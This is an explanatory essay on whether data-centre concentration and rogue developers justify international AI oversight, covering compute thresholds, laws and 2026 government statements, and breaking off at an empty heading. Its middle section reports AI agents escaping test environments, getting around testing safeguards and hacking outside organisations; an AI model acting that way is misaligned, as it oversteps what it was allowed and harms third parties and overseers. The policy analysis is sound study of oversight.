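# Data-centre concentration and rogue AI developers as grounds for international AI oversight

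## The two arguments and the terms they rest on

International oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) would mean states jointly supervising the development of advanced AI. They would agree on rules for developers, gather information about whether developers follow them, and act when they do not. Some proposals take as their model the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. Supporters make two arguments. The first is that inspectors would know where to look, because developers train the most capable AI systems in a small number of very large data centres. The second is that governments have a reason to send inspectors, because some developers may train such systems outside any rules.

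The observation about data-centre concentration bears on whether oversight is practicable, and the one about rogue developers bears on whether it is necessary. People often present them together, but they belong to separate arguments, and either argument can fail without undermining the other.

### The arguments as premises

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the first argument at length. AI has three technical ingredients: data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, which makes them very hard to control after publication. Chips are physical objects. An inspector can count them, their owner can keep other people off them, and a cluster of many thousands needs a large building and a power supply. As premises:

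- A1. Training a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability existing at the time) takes many specialised chips.
- A2. Those chips sit in a small number of large, power-hungry sites.
- A3. Outsiders can find such sites and inspect them.
- A4. So outsiders can check whether developers keep to rules on training.

The second argument is shorter:

- B1. Harm from advanced AI crosses borders.
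- B2. A single developer outside the rules can cause such harm.
- B3. So no state's own rules are enough to protect it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a very demanding version of the second argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that anyone who builds it, anywhere, endangers everyone, so a halt has to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a pact between the two countries without global enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. They acknowledge that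 these estimates cover only the time needed to reach the 2025 frontier, and that it is unclear how long anyone would need to get from there to superintelligence.

B1 is true of only some harms. Sastry and colleagues mention pathogen designs that people could share worldwide, computer viruses, and a future model that spreads itself through networks like a worm. A government that uses AI to watch its own citizens does most of its damage at home, so the second argument gives other states much less reason to intervene.

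B3 is the claim that domestic rules leave a gap, and it also leaves open whether an international overseer would close it. States might instead invest in defence, for example by hardening their computer networks. Scher and colleagues consider this and reject it, because they expect at least one AI-enabled attack to be cheap to mount and far too hard to stop. Someone who expects defences to keep up can accept B3 and still see little need for inspectors.

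### Compute, training and inference

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its output. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write code. Training and inference both require compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply.

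The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. Total FLOP, which measures the size of a training run, is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures the speed of a chip. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

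For language models a rule of thumb gives the size of a run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. Processing the token takes about two of these (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, also gives two operations for the first step. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on about 17 trillion tokens, therefore needs roughly 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 10^26 FLOP. The rule fails for some designs, such as image networks that use the same parameter many times. Where it holds, an overseer who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate the compute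 without having monitored the training run.

A data centre for this work consists mainly of chips, a high-speed network, cooling and a power connection. The chips do the arithmetic, and the network joins them because chips that train one model together must keep exchanging results. According to Sastry and colleagues, such a site can cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars, and its owner has to go through a complex process to get permits and electricity. Much of the case for A3 rests on these features of the site rather than on the chips, which are small.

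Inference on one copy of a frontier model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, according to Sastry and colleagues. In total, inference uses more compute than training does, but it can happen in many places at once. If a developer publishes a model's parameters (an open-weight model) or a thief steals them, other people can run copies without inspectors knowing. A4 is therefore a claim about rules on training. Scher and colleagues accept that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control inference as well, by more invasive means.

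There is also a gap within the first argument, between A3 and A4. Someone can find a data centre without knowing what its chips are computing. Sastry and colleagues point out that the owner would have to monitor and report how customers use the machines, which raises privacy problems, and separate AI work from the other work most data centres do.

### A run of 10^26 FLOP

This example uses a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The first model in Epoch AI's dataset trained with more compute than that was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and Epoch AI extrapolates that about 30 notable models will have passed that level by the start of 2027. The developer in the example has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP per second. The run achieves 40% of that speed because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The speed and the 40% are round assumptions.

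100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Sixteen chips, which together perform 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second, would need about 500 years to do the same job. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep at most 16 chips outside a monitored site, counted in H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would supply the same capacity). That many cost about $500,000 in 2025.

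The large cluster is also hard to overlook. Sastry and colleagues give 10.2 kilowatts for a machine with eight H100s, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips draw about 128 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. They cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. The 16 chips draw about 20 kilowatts, which would not stand out on any electricity grid.

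The contrast between 29 days and 500 years illustrates the first argument, but it holds for only one moment in time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. If that continued for four years, a developer could match today's 10^26 FLOP model with about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the 16 chips would need about six years. After seven years of the trend, they would need less than three months. The frontier would have advanced by then, so the small cluster would be producing a model that was behind it. Whether that is reassuring depends on whether the danger lies in being at the frontier or in reaching a fixed level of capability.

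The other weak point is that developers may be able to train one model across separate clusters, which is called distributed training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would exempt small clusters from monitoring because they cannot carry out a large training run, but it concedes that progress in distributed training may invalidate that reasoning. In the example, 6,250 exempt clusters of 16 chips hold as many chips as the large site. A developer would still have to buy 100,000 chips unnoticed and get them to work together over slower connections.

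### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or of cluster capacity, above which a rule applies. Legislators have written such thresholds into law. Heim and Koessler defend them as an initial filter because a regulator can calculate training compute cheaply and estimate it before the run begins, and outsiders such as cloud providers can confirm it. But compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, so in their view crossing a threshold should trigger notification and testing but should not by itself determine which precautions a developer must take.

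Scher and colleagues' limit on unmonitored clusters has to support much stricter rules. They would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. On the assumptions of the example, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the upper threshold but only 18 days to reach the lower one. The limit therefore makes the ban fairly hard to evade for now, but does very little to prevent evasion of the approval rule.

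Any fixed number also goes out of date. Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), would let an international agency lower the limit as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler see reasons to lower thresholds but also to raise them, since experience may show that models of a certain size pose little risk. The alternative is a capability threshold, which is based on what a model can do. More than 20 leaders used that term in September 2026 when they asked UN members to explore a new institution, but their statement did not specify the levels, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Capability is closer to what people fear, but it is much harder to measure, and nobody can measure it before a model exists.

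### Concentration of sites, companies and countries

"Concentration" can refer to sites, companies or countries, and each makes a different part of oversight easier. If most AI compute is at a few sites, inspectors have few places to visit. If a few companies own most of it, a regulator can learn about most of it from a handful of reports. If a few countries host most of it, a treaty needs few signatures to cover most of it, though any one of those governments can make the treaty fail by not joining.

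Chips can be concentrated by company or country without being concentrated by site. If five companies owned all AI chips and spread them over thousands of small buildings, company reporting would still work, but site inspection would become very expensive. If one country hosted nearly everything, it could do most of the checking under its own law, and other states would mainly have to decide whether they trusted it. A chip can also be in one country, belong to a company from a second and be used by a developer in a third. A2 as written is about sites, so figures for companies or countries support it only indirectly.

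Chip manufacturing is also concentrated. Sastry and colleagues report that one company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML produces. This concentration makes it easier to track chips from the factory onwards, but it is little evidence of where they end up.

### Rogue developers, rogue states and rogue agents

Public debate uses "rogue" to describe developers, states and AI systems. A rogue developer is a company, group or state body that develops advanced AI outside the rules that bind others, whether it breaks those rules or works in a country that never adopted them. A rogue state is a government that stays out of an agreement or secretly violates it, either by running a project itself or by sheltering someone else's. A rogue agent is an AI system that does things it was not authorised to do, whoever built it.

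In 2026 the news was mostly about rogue agents. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported in September that OpenAI had announced in July that its agents had escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. The article added that models from Anthropic and Meta had also "gone rogue" and hacked other organisations during tests. All three developers are large, well-known companies, and a map of the world's data centres would not have prevented the incidents.

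Such incidents support B1 to some extent, since the damage reached organisations that had no part in the tests. They do not support B2, which concerns developers outside the rules. If anything, they suggest that rules can cover every developer and still be too weak, which is a separate problem. Roughly 400 scientists have asked for containment standards and a registry of security incidents (CNA, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, October 2026), but these measures depend on developers cooperating. A hidden project would not report to a registry, so it would have to be detected and then pressured in some way. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who did not sign the scientists' call, has attributed the incidents mainly to engineering failures.

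### What would test each premise

The two arguments together also depend on a condition that appears in neither list. Monitoring can catch a dangerous rogue developer only if causing serious cross-border harm takes more compute than someone can hide. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed, while distributed training and physical concealment increase the amount that can be hidden. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to find data centres that are underwater, or otherwise hidden and run with strict secrecy.

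| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A1: frontier training takes many chips | Measurements of training compute and of progress in algorithms | Frontier models from small clusters |
| A2: the chips sit in few large sites | Counts of chips by site, with company and country figures as indirect support | Large runs spread over many small sites |
| A3: outsiders can find and inspect the sites | The record of nuclear, chemical and biological inspection; designs for monitoring | Large facilities that stayed hidden for years |
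| A4: outsiders can check rules on training | Tests of monitoring methods | Forbidden training that passes as permitted work |
| B1: harm crosses borders | Incidents, and analysis of possible misuse | Harm that stays with the developer's own country |
| B2: one developer outside the rules is enough | Cases of developers who evaded rules or had none | Outsiders who stay too far behind to do serious damage |
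| From B3 to joint oversight | Theory and history of when states keep agreements | States that gain more by cheating or staying out |

Official statements fit none of these rows well. A head of government's declaration that AI risks cross borders is good evidence of which argument that government is prepared to act on, but poor evidence that the risks do cross borders.

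## What governments have said, and which reason each gives

Governments that want international oversight of AI mostly cite rogue agents, the power of a few companies, or people who might use AI to make weapons. They rarely cite data centres, and leaders who discuss them usually want more of them on their own territory. Compute matters much more in legislation. The European Union and some US states use the amount of training compute to decide which developers have extra duties.

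### Early statements and the nuclear comparison

In June 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he favoured an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. A month later he told the Security Council that AI tools differ from nuclear material because people can move them around the world with very little trace. This is true of finished models but not of the chips that train them, so his caveat is mainly an argument against controlling inference. Guterres also appointed a 39-member advisory body that year, and the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*.

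In November 2023, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. Dawn's *UK, US, China sign safety pledge at AI summit* reported that the United States and China were among them. According to Computer Weekly, the signatories' reasons included deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control. They set up no inspections, so signing committed them to little. A follow-up declaration in Seoul in 2024, which the UK government published, was largely about cooperation on safety research and shared best practices.

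Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, returned to the nuclear comparison in July 2026. The National reported that she called AI potentially the "greatest security challenge of the next decade" and drew a parallel with nuclear safety efforts after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Guterres backed her call for international cooperation. Her comparison could mean that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, or that inspectors could check it in a similar way. Only the second meaning depends on large, visible facilities, and The National's summary is too brief to show which she meant.

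### The call led by Finland and Norway

On 21 September 2026 Finland's President Alexander Stubb and Norway's Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint appeal to companies, governments and UN members. Their first reason, which is about rogue agents, is that AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Their second is that scientists and executives are warning about the pace of development. The appeal does not mention data centres, chips or computing power, or developers outside the rules.

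The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could "enable verification", but they do not specify what it would verify. It might check test results or inspect data centres, tasks that need very different powers.

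To explain his motive, Støre told the NTB news agency that the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). He also compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison fits his motive only loosely, because IAEA inspectors check that states are not secretly diverting nuclear material, whereas Støre is worried about companies that have announced the danger themselves. An overseer of those companies would need access to models and safety tests more than a map of data-centre sites.

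Reports differ on how many countries signed. The launch list has 22 names, including Finland's president and prime minister and Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, so it covers 20 countries plus the Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported 21 countries plus the Commission. The call was still open for signatures, so another country may have joined overnight. The higher figure may instead count Finland twice, since the launch list has 21 national politicians.

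Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Their absence matters more than the exact number of signatories. Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration* (2026) suggested that France might prefer to launch its own text.

France launched an initiative on 9 November. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants say they are acting because frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact", so no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. This is premise B1, that harm crosses borders, plus the claim that development does too. The participants promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their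 risks. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as signatories, along with companies and civil society groups. The leaders of Britain and Japan and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the video meeting, but their countries were not on that list.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the companies that signed Macron's Paris Call and promised mechanisms for shutting systems down. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks any means of enforcement.

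### The Security Council and the General Assembly

As president of the Security Council, France had already convened a meeting on AI on 23 September. A European diplomat told reporters beforehand that the aim was to draw attention to the practical risks of AI losing control. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, briefed the Council, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face.

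Bengio named three threats: catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). In the first argument, having few owners makes oversight easier, but Bengio sees power in few hands as one of the dangers that call for cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a related point when he said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026)).

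Anthropic's Dario Amodei came closest to proposing verification between states. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that everyone could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. States would then build systems to evaluate what frontier models can do and verify whether others keep their commitments. He also wanted common tests for loss of control and misuse, and a system for reporting incidents that affect global security.

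British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband's reason for oversight was governments' dependence on companies. He said AI's own founders were warning governments not to leave the prevention of disaster to them, and that "we cannot outsource to private companies the first duty of government". In the *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026), he asked for rigorous testing, enough transparency for governments to understand what companies are doing, and stronger defences against AI-enabled incidents. Stronger defences are the alternative to inspection that the second argument does not rule out, but Miliband proposed them in addition to oversight.

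French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the Security Council meeting, said that AI's capabilities should not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged states to write rules together within the UN. Russia's deputy ambassador also gave priority to human control, but he wanted each state to decide on its own controls and said any dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus. Shang and Tan (2026) reported both speeches for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*.

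Guterres had by then named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and inequality. He welcomed the Finnish and Norwegian call the day it was launched and repeated its proposal for an institution, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, was the one who spoke of rogue actors. His General Assembly speech listed three categories of risk: loss of control over autonomous systems, the risk that "rogue actors could use AI to create bioweapons or other weapons of mass destruction", and economic, social and political disruption. The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Foreign Minister warns it’s too late to pause AI development* dates the speech to 26 September, but The Irish Times reports that he spoke on the Sunday, which was the 27th.

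Balakrishnan supports the second argument only in part, because his rogue actors are users of AI who need not develop it. A terrorist group could misuse a model that a law-abiding company trained and published, and inspecting hidden data centres would not stop it. He also thought it was too late for a pause, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money that companies stand to make. He asked states to explore a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, similar to the UN's approach to climate change, and perhaps an institution to set technical standards. His prime minister, Lawrence Wong, had said Singapore signed the Finnish and Norwegian call because the risks cross borders and effective safeguards therefore need international cooperation (The Straits Times).

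### American opposition and Chinese support for a UN role

President Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that his country "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. His reason was competition. He said that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and that he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He did promise to watch AI closely through the Department of Justice, so he objected to international control but not to all supervision.

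Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, spoke for the United States at the Security Council the next day. He said international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Unlike Trump, he argued that governments cannot effectively regulate a technology that nobody fully understands yet, as 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026) reported. He told the Council that rapid progress was no reason to pause. In his view, governments should build up their own expertise and institutions and limit international cooperation to sharing best practices.

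China did not sign the Finnish and Norwegian call, but its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the same meeting that the UN had an important role and asked states to "form a consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". He also criticised "exclusive small circles" in technology, which he said served a few major powers that wanted to monopolise technological advantages. He was referring to Pax Silica, an American initiative to make supply chains for AI and chips less dependent on China. Fu's reason was therefore dependence on a few countries, and he was at least as concerned with access to the technology as with its supervision.

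The two governments' positions are closer than their speeches make them sound. A framework that requires consensus would give every participant a veto, and Fu did not offer to admit inspectors to Chinese data centres in the remarks quoted by The Irish Times. The governments clearly differ on whether to negotiate at the UN, which China accepts and the United States does not.

### From the incident channel to "joint guardrails"

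Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, and on 26 September the US and Chinese governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). Trump said he did not want deeper cooperation: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, asked outside experts what the channel might cover. Their answers are guesses, not agreed terms. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished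 accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks.

Triolo also said that before the channel could work, each government would need a domestic system requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and assign technical staff to the job. Such a channel would address rogue agents at companies that report to their government, but it would do little about a rogue developer, because a government cannot pass on information it does not have.

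By mid-November the channel was still not operational, and officials were relying on direct contact. Bessent said in the week of 9 November that the two sides would use the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and to share methods for testing advanced systems. Other planned talks concerned misuse of AI, according to VOA (2026).

A few days before the summit, the United States and nine partners announced the San Francisco Declaration, promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the declaration and the Finnish and Norwegian call, so some governments see no conflict between American supply-chain security and a possible UN institution. A Chinese spokesperson repeated her country's objection to closed groupings.

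Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second wording covers much less than the first. Neither limits how anyone trains AI or requires either country to let the other check. Bessent added that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He used the worry about another country's models as a reason to stay ahead, though it could also support joint oversight. Earlier that week the Commerce Department had restricted Chinese organisations' rental of advanced chips in overseas data centres.

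On 20 November Trump went further than Bessent. He told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for their two countries because "there really is no third place", India TV reported. He did not say what the guardrails would be. His reason was concentration by country, with two countries so far ahead that an agreement between them would cover the field. That is a reason to leave other countries out of the negotiations, whereas Guterres and the Finnish and Norwegian signatories want all UN members to take part.

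The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne listed tariffs as the unfinished business for that meeting.

### Data centres as national assets

At the same press conference, Trump said he would not let data centres go to other countries, because "China will take all of them". He then softened this, saying American companies could build abroad but he would put "a tremendous tax" on them. Rainey (2026), in *Trump Defends Data Centers*, noted that the president gave no details and had not yet discussed the idea with his staff. Trump was also urging American towns to accept data centres, shortly after midterm elections in which voters had shown considerable hostility to them.

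His stated reason was competition with China, and he did not connect the threat with safety or inspection. The threat could still affect oversight, because if American companies stopped building abroad, more of the world's AI compute would be in the United States and other governments would have to rely more on American assurances.

Other governments want data centres for the opposite reason, to become less dependent on the United States. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after an American export-control decision. *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts* (Aerdts, 2026), a Dutch minister's reply to questions from parliament, confirms that users in the Netherlands and the rest of Europe abruptly lost access because of this domestic American decision, in which Europe had no say.

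Four days after the shutdown, Dutch members of parliament Klos and Dassen (2026) argued in a proposed motion, *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen*, that access to AI must not depend on unilateral decisions by other countries. They asked their government to work with European partners on the conditions for developing frontier models, including high-quality computing infrastructure. According to NL Digital Government, the Dutch national strategy aims to reduce dependence on other countries and to reach international agreements to manage risks such as misuse.

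These aims partly conflict. The more countries build frontier-scale data centres, the more signatures a treaty needs. Omar Al Olama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, acknowledged a similar conflict at a meeting in Dubai. He expected governments to build their own data centres and models so that they would not be "at the mercy of a company". But he said that if everyone deployed AI in their own way on their own infrastructure, there would be many more ways for things to go wrong and harm people.

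### The reasons side by side

| Who | Date | Reason given | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 countries at Bletchley | November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | International cooperation on risks |
| Yvette Cooper, UK | July 2026 | AI as a major security threat | International cooperation |
| Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission (Stubb–Støre call) | 21 September 2026 | Rogue agents; the pace of development | Mandatory testing, incident reports, a possible international institution |
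| Donald Trump, US | 22 September 2026 | The American lead over China | No international control |
| Michael Kratsios, US | 23 September 2026 | Nobody understands AI well enough to regulate it | National institutions and shared best practices |
| Fu Cong, China | 23 September 2026 | Balancing AI's potential and dangers; monopoly by a few powers | A consensus-based global framework, with a role for the UN |
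| Ed Miliband, UK | 23 September 2026 | Dependence on companies to prevent disaster | Testing, transparency and stronger defences |
| Jean-Noël Barrot, France | 23 September 2026 | Capabilities may outrun control | Common rules within the UN |
| Russia's deputy UN ambassador | 23 September 2026 | The need for human control of AI | Controls that each state sets for itself |
| Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore | 26 or 27 September 2026 | Loss of control, rogue users, social disruption | A UN convention and perhaps an institution |
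| Signatories of the Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | Risks cross borders and no one can manage them alone | Common evaluation and early warnings |
| Donald Trump, US | 20 November 2026 | Only two countries lead in AI | "Joint guardrails" with China |

Nobody in the table cites the existence of large training facilities, or of developers who hide from the rules, as a reason for oversight. Researchers are the ones who make these two arguments in full. Their absence from the table does not necessarily mean that governments reject them, because short political statements are usually about why states should act, and where inspectors would go is negotiated later. But supporters cannot cite these statements as official backing for inspecting data centres.

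### Laws that use training compute as a trigger

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. A developer can argue that its model does not belong in the category, and the Commission can add a smaller model if its capabilities warrant it. The cluster of 100,000 H100s in the earlier example would pass 10^25 FLOP in about three days.

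President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 set separate reporting thresholds for models and clusters. Developers had to tell the US government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, and hand over safety test results. Owners had to report the existence and location of any cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second, if its machines were in a single data centre and connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

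The cluster rule applied the first argument, because it would have given the government a list of large sites. At about 10^15 operations per second per chip, the threshold was equivalent to 100,000 H100s, the size of the cluster in the earlier example. But a company with 150,000 H100s split equally between two distant buildings would have had no cluster to report, although it would still have had to report a large enough training run.

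The order also addressed developers outside American jurisdiction. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models that could aid cyberattacks. Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, a month before xAI released Grok-3, which exceeded the 10^26 threshold.

Some states have since adopted the same threshold. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses the 10^26 threshold too.

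All these laws rely mainly on developers to count and report their own compute. That works for large companies with customers and lawyers, which have a lot to lose from a false report. A rogue developer would not report at all. National borders also limit the laws. The EU can apply its duties to a foreign company that offers a model on the European market, but not to one that trains a model abroad and keeps it there.

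## Measurements of how concentrated AI computing power is

Researchers have published counts of AI chips and the data centres that house them, so outsiders do not have to rely entirely on what developers report. By these counts, AI compute is highly concentrated by country, fairly concentrated by company and much less concentrated by site. The lower concentration by site is a problem for the argument that oversight is practicable, because premise A2 is about sites.

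### A count of AI supercomputers up to March 2025

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected data on about 500 systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025. They included a system if its AI chips were on one campus and it had at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at the time. They found candidates through Google searches, company announcements and existing lists, then looked up each system's chips, owner, location and start date by hand.

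The leading systems' performance grew 2.5-fold a year, with more chips and faster chips contributing about equally. Their power needs doubled every year. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost an estimated $7 billion in hardware and needed about 300 megawatts (MW) of power.

The United States hosted about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset and China about 15%. Companies owned about 80%, up from less than 40% in 2019, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%.

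The main weakness of the data is coverage, which Pilz and colleagues estimate at only 10–20% of the capacity that met their definition, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. Governments are more open about their machines than companies are, so the true private share may be higher. These gaps can also create false trends. China's recorded share rose to about 40% at the start of 2022 and then fell, and the researchers are unsure whether the rise was real. They trust the 2025 country shares more because they could check them against other data. Coverage is also better for the largest training runs, and the data include about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known runs.

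The size of the American lead depends on the unit. In 16-bit arithmetic, American systems had nearly five times the performance of Chinese ones. In H100-equivalents, which weight chips with fast 8-bit arithmetic more heavily, the American total was nearly eight times the Chinese one (850,000 against 110,000).

Epoch AI maintains a successor to this dataset. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* used the 482 clusters in it with known locations and performance, and calculated that the United States had 77.6% of their computing power and China 10.8%. The two datasets overlap heavily, so these figures provide little independent confirmation.

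### Estimating a site's capacity from outside

In 2026 the best public data on individual sites come from Epoch AI's dataset of large data centres. The dataset's *Methodology* describes how analysts start with a rumour about a building and arrive at an estimate of the chips inside.

1. They find the site. News reports, company statements and social media give a rough location, and the analysts then search satellite images of the area. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they recognised the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.
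2. They check that it is a data centre. A warehouse may look similar, but it does not combine large cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.
3. They look for permits. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centres normally need an air-quality permit, and the application gives the number and capacity of the generators. It may also include blueprints and the owner's name.
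4. They convert cooling into power. Nearly all the electricity that chips use ends up as heat, so the type of cooling unit and the number and size of its fans indicate how much power the computing hardware can draw. Epoch AI calls this IT power.
5. They convert power into chips. If they do not know which chips the owner installed, they infer the type from what that company was buying a few months earlier.

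The last two steps use simple formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for other equipment)

The analysts counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

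Few estimates are that accurate. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 500 megawatts (MW) probably has between about 360 and 700 MW. Larger errors happen when analysts misidentify equipment. Analysts first mistook the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of chips.

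Estimates of compute are less certain than estimates of power because satellite images don't show which chips are inside a data centre. Epoch AI's June 2026 table listed Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, in northern China, at about 130,000 H100-equivalents. By September the figure was about 32,000, according to Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data. The September figure assumes the site has 213,211 Nvidia H20s, which are chips weakened to comply with American export controls. The site's 169 MW works out to about 790 watts per H20, including supporting equipment, but each H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100. A different assumption about the chips probably explains most of the fourfold drop.

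The method also depends on public information. Many American local governments put permits online, and some owners publicise their sites. Analysts have less information elsewhere, and only three of the 86 sites in the September data were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes this low count to the limits of open sources and warns against reading it as a measure of where companies are building.

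### Concentration by site

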